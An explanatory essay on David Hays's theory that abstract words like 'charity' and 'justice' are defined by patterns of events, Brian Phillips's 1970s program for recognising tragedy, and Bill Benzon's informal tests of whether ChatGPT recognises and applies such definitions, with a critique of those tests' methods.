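# Bill Benzon's ChatGPT experiments on abstract concepts and David Hays's theory of metalingual definition

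## Hays's theory that stories define abstract words

In the 1970s the computational linguist David Hays proposed metalingual definition, a theory of how abstract words get their meanings. In this theory, a word such as "charity" names a pattern of events, and any story that contains the pattern is a case of charity. Hays hoped that computers would use such definitions to translate texts and find their themes. His former student Bill Benzon returned to the theory to test ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Between December 2022 and 2024, Benzon asked ChatGPT to define abstract words, recognise them in stories, write stories that exhibit them, and apply definitions he supplied. The tests were informal conversations, and he published the transcripts on his blog, New Savanna.

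Hays belonged to the first generation of computational linguists. He worked on machine translation at the RAND Corporation and later taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, where Benzon studied with him in the 1970s. The two went on to write together about computational linguistics for humanists (1976) and the evolution of cognition (1990).

Hays's theory addresses how abstract words such as "justice" get their meaning when people cannot perceive what the words refer to. A child who has seen, heard and patted a few dogs can recognize the next one, so an account of what "dog" means can start from those perceptions. People cannot see, taste, hear, touch or smell justice, as Benzon observes in *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition* (2022), yet in human society it is as real as any physical object. For concrete words, Hays's group adapted a model by William Powers, who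 studied how organisms control what they perceive. Benzon recalls in *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms* (2024) that they reserved metalingual definition for abstract words.

### The neglected characteristic of language

In *Machine Translation and Abstract Terminology* (1977), Hays described four characteristics of language that he considered essential for a designer of translating machines to take into account. Duality of patterning means that a language has separate inventories of sounds and grammatical units, each with its own rules for arrangement. Semanticality is the link between language and the system with which people perceive the world and act on it. Syntacticality is the use of arrangement to show which quality belongs to which thing and who did what to whom. Linguists knew these three well, but Hays thought they had paid too little attention to the fourth, metalinguality, which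 is the human ability to treat a pattern, including a pattern made of words, as a single unit. Without that ability, words such as "sin", "pneumonia", "marriage" and "profit" could not exist, because their connections with perception and action are so complicated.

Hays therefore defined an abstract term as "one for which only verbal definition is possible". Such a term names a pattern, and both the elements of the pattern and the relations between them belong to language or thought. A concrete term can be defined directly through perception or movement. Hays also distinguished abstractness from breadth. "Boy" applies to Tom, Dick and Harry, and "human being" applies more widely, but "human being" is not abstract, because one can see a human being.

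The word "metalingual" comes from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who in 1960 listed six functions of language. The metalingual function is the use of language to talk about language, as when a listener asks "What'd you say?" or a child asks what a word means. Jakobson described this as something speakers do in conversation, but Hays used it to explain how people store meanings. If words can be about words, a string of words can serve in memory as the meaning of a single word.

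Hays expected colleagues to object that metalinguality is only syntax in disguise. In the sentence "you know that butterflies are free", the clause about butterflies is the object of "know", and syntax already deals with objects, so a definition might attach to its word in the same way as the clause attaches to its verb. Hays accepted the comparison but concluded that syntax contains a piece of metalinguality that linguists had failed to notice as something separate. When someone says that the janitor opened the door with a key, a bystander can check by looking that there is a janitor, a door and a key, and that each plays the part the sentence assigns to it. Hays granted, for the sake of argument, that perception could also recognise knowing, or the freedom of butterflies, but he did not grant that it supplies the link between the word "that" and the clause which gives its content. This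 link has to be described inside language, and he held that it is the same kind of link as the one between "pneumonia" and its definition.

The reply is only partly successful. It gives good reason to think that some links between words have no counterpart in perception. But Hays had no evidence about whether speakers use the same mental ability for "that"-clauses and for definitions, and he thought it was too early even to decide whether that ability was linguistic or conceptual.

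### Charity as a pattern

Hays's teaching example was charity. As Benzon recalls it, charity is when someone does something nice for someone else without thought of reward. "Charity" is the definiendum, the word being defined, and the rest is the definiens, the words that define it. In the 1977 paper, Hays wrote only that a charitable person acts without hope of reward.

The definiens of "charity" has places for a giver, a receiver, a nice act, and a condition on what the giver has in mind. Suppose a woman pays a stranger's bus fare and gets off at the next stop. She is the giver, the stranger is the receiver, the payment is the nice act, and nothing suggests that she hoped to gain by it. The story fits the pattern, so it is about charity even though the word never occurs in it. A story about a surgeon who operates for free in a village clinic fits the same pattern. If the woman had paid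 because she recognised the stranger as the manager of a firm where she had applied for a job, the visible events would be the same, but the story would no longer be about charity. That is why Benzon wrote in *narrative and abstraction some problems* (2013) that charity "inheres in the entire pattern" and not in any one participant.

"Reward" then needs its own definition. An orange, a piece of jewelry, a vacation in Bermuda and a kiss on the cheek can all be rewards, but they share no physical characteristic that identifies them as rewards. The definition of charity therefore contains a second abstract term, whose definition may contain a third. In *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon asked ChatGPT for a common-sense definition of "reward", and the answer contained "behavior", "achievement" and "incentive", each of which can be defined in the same way. A few general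 patterns could thus underlie a large part of the vocabulary.

In *ChatGPT explores the metalingual definition of some concepts from science* (2024), Benzon allows that the definition of an abstract word need not be a story, though a story may be the clearest form. This is a significant concession because it replaces the bold claim that stories define abstract words with the claim that words can define words, which any dictionary supports. Hays himself took the broader position in 1977, when he let an abstract definition contain any relation that might occur in a text of the same language.

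Hays rejected definition by a checklist of features, calling it "an oversimplification to the point of worthlessness". He contrasted a charitable person with a patronising one. Both may give the same money to the same people, but the charitable person acts without hope of reward, while the patronising one acts to obtain social deference. The two definitions share most of their events and differ in one participant's purpose, which a definition can capture only if it has a structure of people, acts and motives. The distinction is also hard to translate. Hays thought many languages probably lack a matching pair of words, so a translator into such a language has to choose a vaguer term and add an explanation. A translator from such a language has to search the text for signs that the giver expects something.

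Writers can use these definitions to suggest a word without naming it. A physician can hint to a patient about cancer, and a novelist can describe a character who gives generously and avoids every possible reward, leaving the reader to think of charity. Hays argued that a machine needs definitions it can search in both directions to handle such passages. Forward lookup goes from "charity" to a definition that contains "reward", while reverse lookup goes from "reward" to the definitions that contain it, and so to "charity". Benzon later tried reverse lookup on ChatGPT by giving it definitions and asking for the word.

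Hays applied the same mechanism to whole texts, defining a text's theme as an abstract term whose definition the whole text matches. In science, he thought, the theme is what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. For example, it helps a translator of a psychology paper to know beforehand that the paper follows the stimulus-response pattern, because that may settle many choices of terminology. "Might a machine someday extract a theme from a text?" Hays asked, and answered that he thought so. He expected it to use pattern recognition, as programs for parsing sentences and proving theorems already did. He thought a culture has a large number of such patterns, but perhaps not too many for the next generation of computers.

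### Phillips's program for tragedy

Brian Phillips, another of Hays's students at Buffalo, turned the theory into a working program. In *A Model for Knowledge and Its Application to Discourse Analysis*, Phillips (1979) used a cognitive network, a diagram in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled arcs stand for relations between them. Researchers in the 1970s used such networks to represent knowledge in a computer. Phillips's example of an abstract word was "tragedy", which he defined as a situation in which someone's good act results in his death. Benzon has pointed out that this definition leaves out Macbeth and Othello, but it was simple enough to program.

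The network for tragedy contains two events, an act and a death. An agent arc connects the act with the person who performs it, and another arc attaches the quality "good" to the act. An experiencer arc connects the death with the person who dies. In Phillips's scheme, an experiencer is a living participant who does not bring the event about. A cause arc leads from the act to the death. These arcs would also fit a story in which one man's good deed kills another man. Phillips excluded such stories by adding two "manifestation" arcs, which tie the agent and the experiencer to a single node so that they count as two appearances of the same person. A metalingual arc joins the word "tragedy" to the whole structure. Phillips used the same kind of arc for sentences such as "Peter believes Fred chased the cat", in keeping with Hays's view that embedded clauses and definitions involve the same link.

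To match a story with a definition, the program first looks for a general fact behind each statement in the story. Given that Marv gobbled the caviar, it moves from "gobble" to "eat", from "Marv" to "person" and from "caviar" to "food" to reach the stored fact that people eat food. If a general fact is part of a definition, the program also checks that one event causes the other and that the same person appears wherever the definition requires it. Phillips's example was "poison", which he defined as "Someone ingests something that makes him ill". If John eats worms and this makes Fred sick, both halves of the definition match, but the program rejects the story because the person who eats is not the one who gets sick. When everything fits, the program can replace the matching passage with the abstract word. The result has the same form as any other statement in the network, so it can in principle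 help match another definition.

Phillips had a mathematical reason for treating the identity check as a separate kind of process. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can climb from "caviar" to "food". But a definition can contain any number of recurring participants, and the program has to pair each one with its counterpart in the story. Phillips compared this with recognising strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by exactly as many b's. No finite automaton can do that for every n, because it can't keep an unlimited count.

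Phillips wrote the program in SNOBOL, a text-processing language, on a CDC 6400 computer. The program had no parser and could not read English, so the stories had to be translated into network form before they were entered. Most of his test material was about drowning. He asked freshmen in linguistics and English to write short drowning stories of the kind that might fill a column in the New York Times. He hypothesized that an acceptable story must explain why the victim was in the water and could not get out.

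Phillips presents the program's analysis of two of these stories. In one, Horatio Smith drowns when his boat overturns on the Niagara River. The program filled the gaps with stored facts: a capsizing can injure people and put them in the water, injured people may be unable to act, and people in water who are unable to act may drown. In the other, a man's car takes a wrong turn off the highway and plunges into a river. The story mentions a body, but the program had to infer that the man fell and that he drowned. Both stories fit the drowning pattern.

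The program applied the definition of tragedy to only one story, which came from the New York Times. A 43-year-old man from Queens drowned in a reservoir after rescuing his son, who had fallen into the water on a fishing trip. The news item does not explain why a man who was able to rescue his son then drowned. The program constructed an explanation in which the man had to get into the water to rescue his son, acting made him weary, and he drowned because weariness left him unable to act. The story fit the definition of tragedy because rescuing is a kind of act that can be called good, drowning is a kind of dying, and the rescuer is the man who died.

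Benzon remembers this work more generously in *Does ChatGPT know what a tragedy is?*, a post in which he gives ChatGPT the same definition in six trials. He writes that Phillips collected simple stories from newspapers, that some were tragedies by the definition and some were not, and that "The system worked." The 1979 paper supports part of this account. Freshmen wrote the drowning stories and one story came from a newspaper, but the paper contains no example of a story that the program tested for tragedy and rejected. Without such an example, it is hard to say how well the definition separated tragedies from other stories.

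Phillips was also more reserved about his results. He called the process "incomplete" because he did not yet understand how one theme sits inside another in such a highly structured network. He also found a "serious flaw" in the tragedy example. The program had not distinguished wanting to do something from doing it, so it treated the rescue as the cause of the father's being in the water, when he must have gone in before he could carry out the rescue. Phillips sketched a better analysis that included goals. He added that the example did not show one abstraction building on another, which is the nesting that Hays's theory most needs. Benzon may have been thinking of the doctoral dissertation that Phillips finished at Buffalo in 1975. The 1979 paper shows only that a computer could store a metalingual definition and match it with a story if someone had already put the story into network form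 and given the network the right facts about boats, water and fatigue.

### Metaphor, and where the definitions stop

Lakoff and Johnson (1980) explained abstract words without using stories. In *Metaphors We Live By*, they argued that people understand abstract things largely by borrowing the structure of more concrete ones. For example, English speakers talk of attacking positions and shooting down arguments because they conceive of argument as war, and of spending, wasting and budgeting time because they conceive of it as money. They thought love, time and morality were among the concepts that "require metaphorical definition", because people do not understand them clearly enough in their own terms for everyday purposes.

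Benzon agrees that metaphor also helps form abstract concepts. "Both mechanisms are needed," he wrote in *narrative and abstraction some problems*, and his 1990 paper with Hays had already listed metaphor among four ways of forming them. The definition of charity could even contain a term, such as "reward", that people understand through a metaphor. He disputes, however, that metaphor accounts for every abstract concept. Lakoff and Johnson treat a journey as something concrete that helps people understand love. But journeys have obstacles, and an obstacle may be a log across the road, a pack of wolves, an avalanche or a fallen bridge. No single image covers them all. "Obstacle" is abstract in the same way as "reward", so the metaphor starts from something that already needs a definition. This is a sound argument against metaphor as the only mechanism, but it does little to explain words that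 are hard to define with stories. Nobody has offered a story that defines "time", and it is difficult to imagine one that would not already use the notion of time.

Lakoff and Johnson also deny that people usually sort things by fixed conditions. A beanbag chair counts as a chair because it is close enough to a typical chair. Phillips's matching rejected a passage if even one counterpart was missing. People's actual judgments about charity seem to depend more on closeness to a typical case. A donor who gives generously and also enjoys seeing her name on the hospital wall is a borderline case of charity.

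Nesting also means that a person who knew no words could not learn a first one from a dictionary, because every entry leads to other entries and eventually back to itself. Some words must get their meaning in another way, and in Hays's theory these are the concrete terms. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues tried to work out how many such words a language needs by treating a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They repeatedly removed words that defined no other remaining word. When they could remove no more, about 10% of the dictionary was left, which they called the Kernel. They estimated that the smallest set of words that can define all the rest is about 1% of the dictionary, or 15% of the Kernel.

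That smallest set is the fewest words whose removal leaves no circles in the graph. A reader who already knew those words could learn all the others from definitions, one after another. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains that finding the set for a full dictionary takes a great deal of computation. The dictionary studies simplified the task by keeping only the first definition of each word.

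The figures are encouraging for Hays's theory because they show that a small base can support a very large structure of verbal definitions. They are less helpful in showing whether that base is perceptual. Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, found that people learn the Kernel words at a younger age and that these words are more concrete than the rest, as the theory would suggest. But Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, found that some of the words needed to define the others are more abstract. They also found that a dictionary has many smallest defining sets, which overlap, so the graph alone does not show which words people learn through their senses.

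Not all of the other 99% of the dictionary is abstract in Hays's sense, either. A word like "dog" may well fall outside the smallest set, and a dictionary defines it in words, but people can still learn it by encountering dogs. A program trained only on text cannot learn it that way, which is one reason critics doubt that language models know what they are talking about.

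## Testing ChatGPT on justice and charity

Words such as "justice" and "charity" suit a program trained on text better than "dog" does, because in Hays's theory people also learn them from other words. Benzon signed up for ChatGPT on 1 December 2022 without a research plan. That day he asked it to interpret Steven Spielberg's film *Jaws* through the ideas of René Girard, a theorist who argued that people learn what to desire by imitating one another. Benzon thought ChatGPT recognised Girard's concepts in the film, and within about two weeks he was testing it on more familiar concepts. He published the results for justice and charity on 16 December, in *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition*.

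### Justice in December 2022

Benzon began by asking what justice is. ChatGPT called it the concept of fairness and equality, and added that in law it means the fair and proper administration of the laws. This could serve as a short dictionary entry, but it isn't a story because it doesn't describe anyone's actions. Benzon noticed the same thing in *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT defined "nation" by listing what the members of a nation share. He wondered whether repeatedly looking up the words in such definitions would eventually lead to very general stories, but said he didn't know. Asking for a definition is a weak test because the model's training text must have contained many definitions of justice, and a program could reproduce one without being able to tell a just act from an unjust one.

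Next he asked what Plato says about justice in the *Republic*. ChatGPT replied in three paragraphs that in Plato's just state each person does the work that suits him or her best and the wisest people rule, and that justice is also a virtue of the individual soul, which education can develop. Benzon sent the exchange to John Holbo, who teaches philosophy at the National University of Singapore and has published a book on three of Plato's dialogues. Holbo judged it "definitely better than your average undergraduate 3 paragraph chunk". That seems about right, though the answer has a large gap. ChatGPT mentioned both the state and the soul but left out the parallel between them. Plato divides the soul into three parts, as he divides the state into three classes, and calls a person just when each part does its own work.

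Benzon assumed, though he admitted he didn't know, that ChatGPT was paraphrasing the many discussions of justice in the *Republic* on the web rather than working any of this out from the dialogue. He was content with that, since he regards competent paraphrase as worthwhile intellectual work. If he is right, the answer shows how much ChatGPT had learned about Plato but has little bearing on Hays's theory, which is about finding a pattern in a story.

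The following day Benzon therefore started with a story. Fire traps people in a tall office building, and a man fights his way through the smoke and leads many of them to safety. Nobody dies. The media and the public praise the company's wealthy CEO, who was in the building and did nothing to help. The rescuer is heartbroken, but he knows his true reward is having saved lives. Benzon meant to ask whether we see justice being served in this story but accidentally left out the verb "see". ChatGPT answered as if the sentence were complete. When he later asked whether it was grammatical, ChatGPT said no and corrected it.

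ChatGPT responded that justice did not seem to be served, because the rescuer had risked his life and received no thanks, while a man who had done nothing got the attention. It also wrote that the satisfaction of saving lives was important but did not replace the recognition the rescuer deserved.

ChatGPT's verdict is right and its reasons refer to the right events, but the task was easier than it looks. ChatGPT had written the story in an earlier session. Benzon pointed out that it kept nothing from one session to the next, so it was not remembering what it had meant by the story. It didn't need to, because the narrator's wording supplies the answer. The rescuer suffers from a "lack of gratitude and fairness", he is "cheated", he twice fails to get the recognition he deserved, and he holds his head high "despite the unfairness of it all". ChatGPT had defined justice as fairness the day before,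 so a reader could get from "unfairness" to "no justice" without following the events involving the fire and the CEO. The question also supplied the word "justice" and needed only a yes or a no. The answer goes against the narrator's wording only in refusing to accept inner satisfaction as enough, since the story ends by calling it the true reward.

Benzon then asked ChatGPT to define justice again, and this time it paired fairness with "moral rightness". Finally he asked it to change the story so that justice is served. The new version repeats the first three paragraphs word for word, up to the point where the fire is out and everyone is alive. Then the media and the public celebrate the rescuer, and the CEO thanks him.

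Rewriting the story is harder than judging it, because ChatGPT had to identify which part of the story was unjust. It kept the fire and the rescue, which were not unjust, and changed who got the credit. The rescuer now receives the praise he earned, and the CEO no longer receives undeserved praise. A program that merely associated justice with happy endings might have given the rescuer a medal and left the CEO's false reputation in place. This rewrite is the best evidence on justice from the December sessions, but it would be stronger if ChatGPT had not already explained the injustice when it judged the story earlier in the same session, since it could use that explanation as a guide.

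### Fritzon's questions about charity

The charity exchange came from Richard Fritzon (Benzon elsewhere spells the name Fritzson), who had studied with Hays at the same time as Benzon. Fritzon first asked whether it is an act of charity if he gives someone money and gets something in return. ChatGPT replied that it depends on the intention. It said that giving money to help a person buy food or clothing, while expecting nothing back, is charity, but paying for a product or service is not. Fritzon then asked whether it is still charity if the person thanks him. ChatGPT said it is, as long as he did not give the money in order to be thanked.

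Hays defined charity as when "someone does something nice for someone else without thought of reward". The two people in this definition correspond to Fritzon and the person who gets his money, both of whom appear in the questions. Where Hays has "does something nice", ChatGPT had "a voluntary act of giving", which is narrower. A man who clears the snow from a neighbour's steps has done something nice but hasn't given the neighbour anything in the ordinary sense. ChatGPT also mentioned helping the recipient "in their time of need", a condition that Hays's definition doesn't include. A woman who pays a millionaire's bus fare on a whim would meet Hays's definition, but it is unclear whether she would meet ChatGPT's.

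The match is closest in the last clause, where Hays had "without thought of reward" and ChatGPT had "without expecting anything in return". Both make charity depend on what the giver has in mind beforehand, not on what happens afterwards. A gift is still charity if the recipient unexpectedly gives something back, but not if the giver was hoping for something, even if nothing comes.

Fritzon's question about thanks also tests ChatGPT's understanding of "reward", which is itself an abstract concept. A program that understood rewards only as money or goods would have no reason to count thanks as one. ChatGPT listed "thanks or recognition" among the returns a giver might seek. This resembles Hays's contrast between the charitable person and the patronising one, who gives to obtain social deference.

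Benzon concluded that ChatGPT has "a pretty decent command" of charity as Hays defined it, and argued from this that it has a more general competence. The transcript supports him on the clause about reward. When asked about getting something in return, ChatGPT could have answered simply that exchanges are not charity, but it raised the giver's intention even though Fritzon had said nothing about motives. However, the questions were easier because the motives were unstated. ChatGPT could describe what would follow from each possible motive without deciding which one the giver had. In both answers, ChatGPT also described how people typically define an act of charity, so it may have been drawing on a stock definition. A harder test would be a story in which the motive shows only in what people do, such as the one about the job applicant who pays a manager's bus fare.

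In another session on charity, included in his working paper *Discursive Competence in ChatGPT, More Talking with Dragons* (2023), Benzon asked ChatGPT for stories that exhibit charity and for a definition of the word, then moved on to honor. The stories show whether ChatGPT can produce the pattern, but they don't test whether it can infer a motive, because the writer of a story can decide what the giver wants.

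### Stories without the word "justice"

Benzon returned to justice in a post dated 7 June 2024, according to LessWrong's *Language & Linguistics*, an index of posts on the online forum where he republishes many of his blog entries. He asked ChatGPT for a story about justice that never uses the word, and then for another. He meant the restriction to show that, as Hays's theory implies, the meaning of "justice" is not in the word itself.

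In one story, a blacksmith called Alden promises a wealthy merchant a set of iron gates within a fortnight, then promises a poor farmer that he will mend her plow before the harvest. He finishes the plow but misses the deadline for the gates, and the merchant vows to ruin him. At a meeting in the town square, Alden explains that the farmer's need was more urgent. The mayor praises his fairness, the merchant apologises, and Alden promises to finish the gates within a few days. In the other story, a spice seller called Marisol learns that a rich newcomer to the market is using doctored scales and selling adulterated saffron. She and the honest merchants go to the magistrate, who orders the man to repay every customer and bans him from the market until he can prove his honesty.

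In the same session Benzon asked ChatGPT to define justice and got a long definition that lists legal, social, distributive, retributive and restorative justice. He then asked for a definition in one paragraph and another in one sentence. The one-sentence version defines justice as a principle of fairness and moral rightness by which people receive their due and wrongdoing is "appropriately addressed". Benzon observed that the two longer definitions open with much the same information as the one-sentence version. This is truer of the paragraph, because the opening of the long definition mentions benefits and burdens but not wrongdoing. All three definitions contain the word "fairness", as do the definitions from 2022.

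Benzon also asked ChatGPT to explain how the definition relates to the stories. It replied in 112 words that stories bring abstract principles to life and make them easier to relate to. The reply mentions neither Alden nor Marisol and would fit any two stories about justice, so it is no evidence that ChatGPT had matched the parts of the definition with events in the stories.

Benzon ran the more informative test in a new session. He pasted in the stories one at a time and asked what each was about. His prompts did not mention justice. ChatGPT said the blacksmith story was about integrity, fairness and putting the needs of others first, and the market story was about "justice, integrity, and the power of collective action". Benzon then asked whether the blacksmith story could also be about justice. ChatGPT agreed and gave four reasons: Alden chose to help the person in greater need, the town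 became involved, the mayor heard both sides, and the story ended in reconciliation.

Unlike the question about the fire story, an open question of this kind did not let ChatGPT guess between yes and no, and it did not supply the word. ChatGPT found the word for the market story, which is the clearest success in any of the sessions on justice. The blacksmith result is weaker because banning one word had left its nearest synonyms in the story. "Fairness" occurs three times and "integrity" twice, so ChatGPT could have copied its answer from the text.

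Benzon counted both stories as successes. In his introduction he wrote that ChatGPT realises they are about justice. Below the blacksmith answer, he noted that it lacked the word "justice" and that his thesaurus lists "fairness" as the first synonym. He would have been happy with a plain yes to his follow-up question, and he took the four reasons ChatGPT gave as a sign that it knows how to apply a definition to a case.

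However, the follow-up question was leading, and ChatGPT may agree with a suggestion just because someone has made it. Something similar happened in March 2023, when ChatGPT failed to name "nation" from its own definition but accepted the word once Benzon offered it. Asking whether the blacksmith story could be about greed or patriotism would have helped show how readily ChatGPT agrees with such suggestions. Its four reasons are better evidence than its yes, because a reader can check them against the story, and they do refer to events in it. But ChatGPT gave them after accepting the conclusion, and people too can find reasons for a reading that someone else has proposed.

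It is also possible that ChatGPT was right the first time. The market story clearly fits its one-sentence definition of justice, because customers get back what they are due and the magistrate deals with the wrongdoer. The blacksmith story fits poorly, since the merchant was due a set of gates on a certain day, did not get them, and is the one who apologises. ChatGPT argued that Alden's sense of justice goes beyond contractual obligations, but the merchant would dispute that. Many readers might say that the story is about compassion. In that case, ChatGPT's mistake was writing a doubtful example of justice, and its later description of the story was accurate.

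### Stock stories and single runs

Using ChatGPT's own stories saved Benzon from having to find others, but it made the concepts easier to recognize. A model writing about justice will tend to choose characters and phrases associated with justice in its training text, and those associations make the word easier to identify when the same model, or a closely related one, reads the story. ChatGPT's stories also tend to be alike. In a comment on the Language Log post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* (2023), Benzon reported that he had collected more than 300 stories from ChatGPT. Two of the four prompts he used repeatedly, a request for a story and a request for a story about a hero, almost always produced something like a fairy tale. Another commenter suspected that a general prompt activates a limited stock of stories and variations on them.

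The justice stories fit this description. Both 2024 stories are set somewhere "bustling". In each, a respected local tradesperson helps someone poor, a wealthy merchant is in the wrong, an official intervenes, and the last paragraph states the moral. The fire story also has a wealthy man. We can't infer from success with such stories how ChatGPT would do with a newspaper report, or with a story in which the rich man is the victim and the sympathetic farmer is lying.

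Benzon published only one answer to each prompt in the justice sessions, and Fritzon's exchange also has one answer per question. ChatGPT's answers can change from one attempt to the next. In a post of 12 December 2022, Benzon reported asking it three times how many words there are in "John helped Jane to finish her homework", and it answered nine, eight and nine. The sentence has seven words, or eight if the full stop counts, and Benzon later learned that ChatGPT did count it. ChatGPT also showed no knowledge of the trumpeter Bud Herseth in one session but showed some in another. Ten runs of the blacksmith story might have produced "justice" eight times or not at all, and one run is not enough to tell which.

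The 2022 and 2024 sessions are also hard to compare because Benzon did not say which model he used in the later ones. ChatGPT launched with a model called GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released a newer one, GPT-4o, in May 2024, a few weeks before Benzon's post. If he used a newer model, any improvement could come from the model, the better questions, or both.

Benzon also did not decide in advance what would count as a correct answer. This matters little for the fire story, where any reader would accept the verdict, but the result for the blacksmith story depends on it. If "fairness" counts as recognising justice, ChatGPT recognised it in both stories, and otherwise in only one. Giving the same stories to a group of people could have helped to settle this. ChatGPT's answer would look normal if most of them also said "fairness" or "compassion", and would look like a miss if most said "justice". The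 only comparison with people in these sessions is Holbo's remark about undergraduates, which was about the summary of Plato and came from one person who knew that a machine had written it.

Benzon also had no agreed definition of justice to check the answers against. Hays had provided one for charity, but for justice Benzon relied on ChatGPT's own definitions, which are based on "fairness" and "moral rightness" and are too loose to rule out many stories.

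## Testing ChatGPT with supplied definitions and definitions in reverse

For "tragedy", Benzon could check ChatGPT's answers against the definition that Phillips had given his program in the 1970s. In *Does ChatGPT know what a tragedy is?*, he put this definition into the prompt so that ChatGPT would use it rather than whatever else it had learned about the word. Each prompt defined tragedy as when "someone does a good act that results in their death", then asked whether the story that followed, two to four sentences written by Benzon, was an example. He tried six stories, each in a separate session. Three fit the definition and three did not, and ChatGPT answered correctly every time. Benzon republished the trials in a working paper in 2024.

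### Six short stories about tragedy

The stories form pairs that start similarly and end differently. In one pair, John sees that a car has gone off the road into a small river, jumps in and frees the driver. In one version, John then trips, hits his head and dies, and ChatGPT called the story a tragedy. In the other, he follows the driver out and calls an ambulance, and ChatGPT said the story was not a tragedy. In another pair, Mary saves a boy who has run into the street, and a car either misses them both or kills her. In the last pair, Jill distracts a bear from Jack while he puts up their tent. She either dies of her injuries or scares the bear away and laughs about it with Jack.

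The pairs are useful because the good deed is the same in both versions, so ChatGPT could not succeed just by noticing it. But a program that said yes whenever somebody died would get all six right without checking whether the act was good, whether it caused the death, or whether the person who acted was the one who died. Phillips had built all three conditions into his network. Benzon's set has no story like the poison story that Phillips's program rejected, in which the wrong man got sick. A story in which John survives and the driver dies would have tested the same point.

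ChatGPT's explanations seem at first to rule out such a crude method. In all three positive cases it referred to the definition Benzon supplied and matched it with the story, saying that John did a good act by rescuing the driver and that this led to his death. Linking the rescue to his death takes some inference, because John trips after the driver is already free. A reader has to work out that John would not have been in danger if he had not jumped into the river.

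In the three negative cases, however, ChatGPT said that the story did not fit the "traditional" definition of tragedy, in which a protagonist comes to a disastrous end, often through a personal flaw or fate. Benzon had not asked about that definition. His negative stories all end happily, so they fit neither definition, and we cannot tell from a correct "no" which one ChatGPT used. Some of its remarks seem to draw on Phillips's definition, so it may have been mixing the two. It remarked that Mary suffers nothing as a result of her heroic act, and suggested that Benzon could make John's story tragic by adding a bad consequence of the rescue.

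The explanations are also weaker evidence than they look because ChatGPT gave its verdict in the first sentence of every answer. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have helped to produce it. A commenter on the post advised telling ChatGPT not to write the bottom line first. Benzon replied, correctly, that ChatGPT had already got all six right, but following the advice would also have made the explanations more informative.

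Benzon needed stories that the two definitions would classify differently to find out which one ChatGPT was using. Suppose a king is too proud to take advice, banishes the one minister who tells him the truth, loses the war the minister warned him about, and dies in exile. This is a tragedy by the traditional definition, since the king's own flaw ruins him, but not by Phillips's, because he never does a good act. Or suppose a woman pulls a child out of a pond on Monday and a falling roof tile kills her on Friday. This is not a tragedy by Phillips's definition either, because the rescue did not cause her death. But in its answer about Mary, ChatGPT's version of the traditional definition included deaths from "external circumstances beyond their control", which would cover the roof tile. A program that followed this version, or that only looked for a death, would therefore classify both stories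 as tragedies, while one that followed Phillips's definition would classify neither as a tragedy.

Another commenter objected that the definition is bad because neither Oedipus's play nor Hamlet's would count as a tragedy: Oedipus was not doing a good thing when he killed an old man on the road, and Hamlet murders Polonius. Benzon answered that he had said as much in his introduction, and that he was testing whether ChatGPT could apply a simple definition to simple examples. He is right that the objection misses the purpose of the test. A bad definition suits that purpose better than a good one, because it disagrees with the usual meaning more often. The story of Oedipus, with the names changed so that ChatGPT would not recognise it, would have been a better negative case than any of the stories with happy endings.

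Benzon conceded that he could take off points because ChatGPT was "overly chatty", as in its answer about John and the ambulance. But the traditional definition appears in the chatty passages, so they raise a question about what ChatGPT was doing as well as about its style.

### How firmly models hold to a supplied definition

Some evidence suggests that a model of that period might have failed the harder stories. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and three smaller models. In one task the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers supplied definitions of the three labels and then swapped them, so that "contradiction", for example, might come with the definition of "neutral". They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is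 perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and an average of 0.74 with the swapped ones. Its score would have fallen much further if it had followed the swapped definitions, because it would have stopped giving the usual labels. On a more specialised task, sorting posts about mental health, its score fell by half, from 0.35 to 0.17. "Tragedy" is a familiar word, so the first result is probably the better guide to Benzon's trials.

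The best current models follow supplied definitions much more reliably. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions that each state a new meaning for a word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the new meaning, both OpenAI models went back to the ordinary one about 98% of the time. The two meanings therefore lead to different answers, which they don't in Benzon's stories. Following a new meaning in a short question is probably easier than finding a pattern of events in a story, but the strongest models would very likely handle the king and the roof tile.

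A word's usual meaning can change the probabilities behind a model's answer even when the answer is right. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) told small open models that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then compared how likely they were to give "forest" or "hospital" as a word related to "doctor". Wang also tested the same definition with words that have weaker associations, such as "class". One model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, favoured "forest" by about 3,000 to 1 when the word was "doctor", and by about 19 million to 1 when it was "class". The ordinary meaning of "doctor" thus greatly weakened the model's preference for "forest" without reversing it. Wang found such interference, on average, in all 11 models tested. ChatGPT's correct answers about a "traditional" definition that nobody had mentioned could be a visible case of the same effect, although nobody has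 measured it there.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 word pairs. They found that a single later sentence using a word in its ordinary sense could be enough to undo an instruction about its meaning. Benzon's stories never use the word "tragedy", so they did not test the supplied definition in this way.

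### From "nation" to "groups"

In the tragedy trials, Benzon gave ChatGPT a definition in fairly plain words. Hays's theory also has to account for definitions that contain further abstract words, which Benzon had explored a year or so earlier. In *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT*, he reports that on 28 February 2023 he asked for a definition of "nation", picked an abstract term from the answer, asked for its definition, and repeated the process. The chain went from "nation" to "culture", "beliefs", "evidence", "observation", "understand" and "groups".

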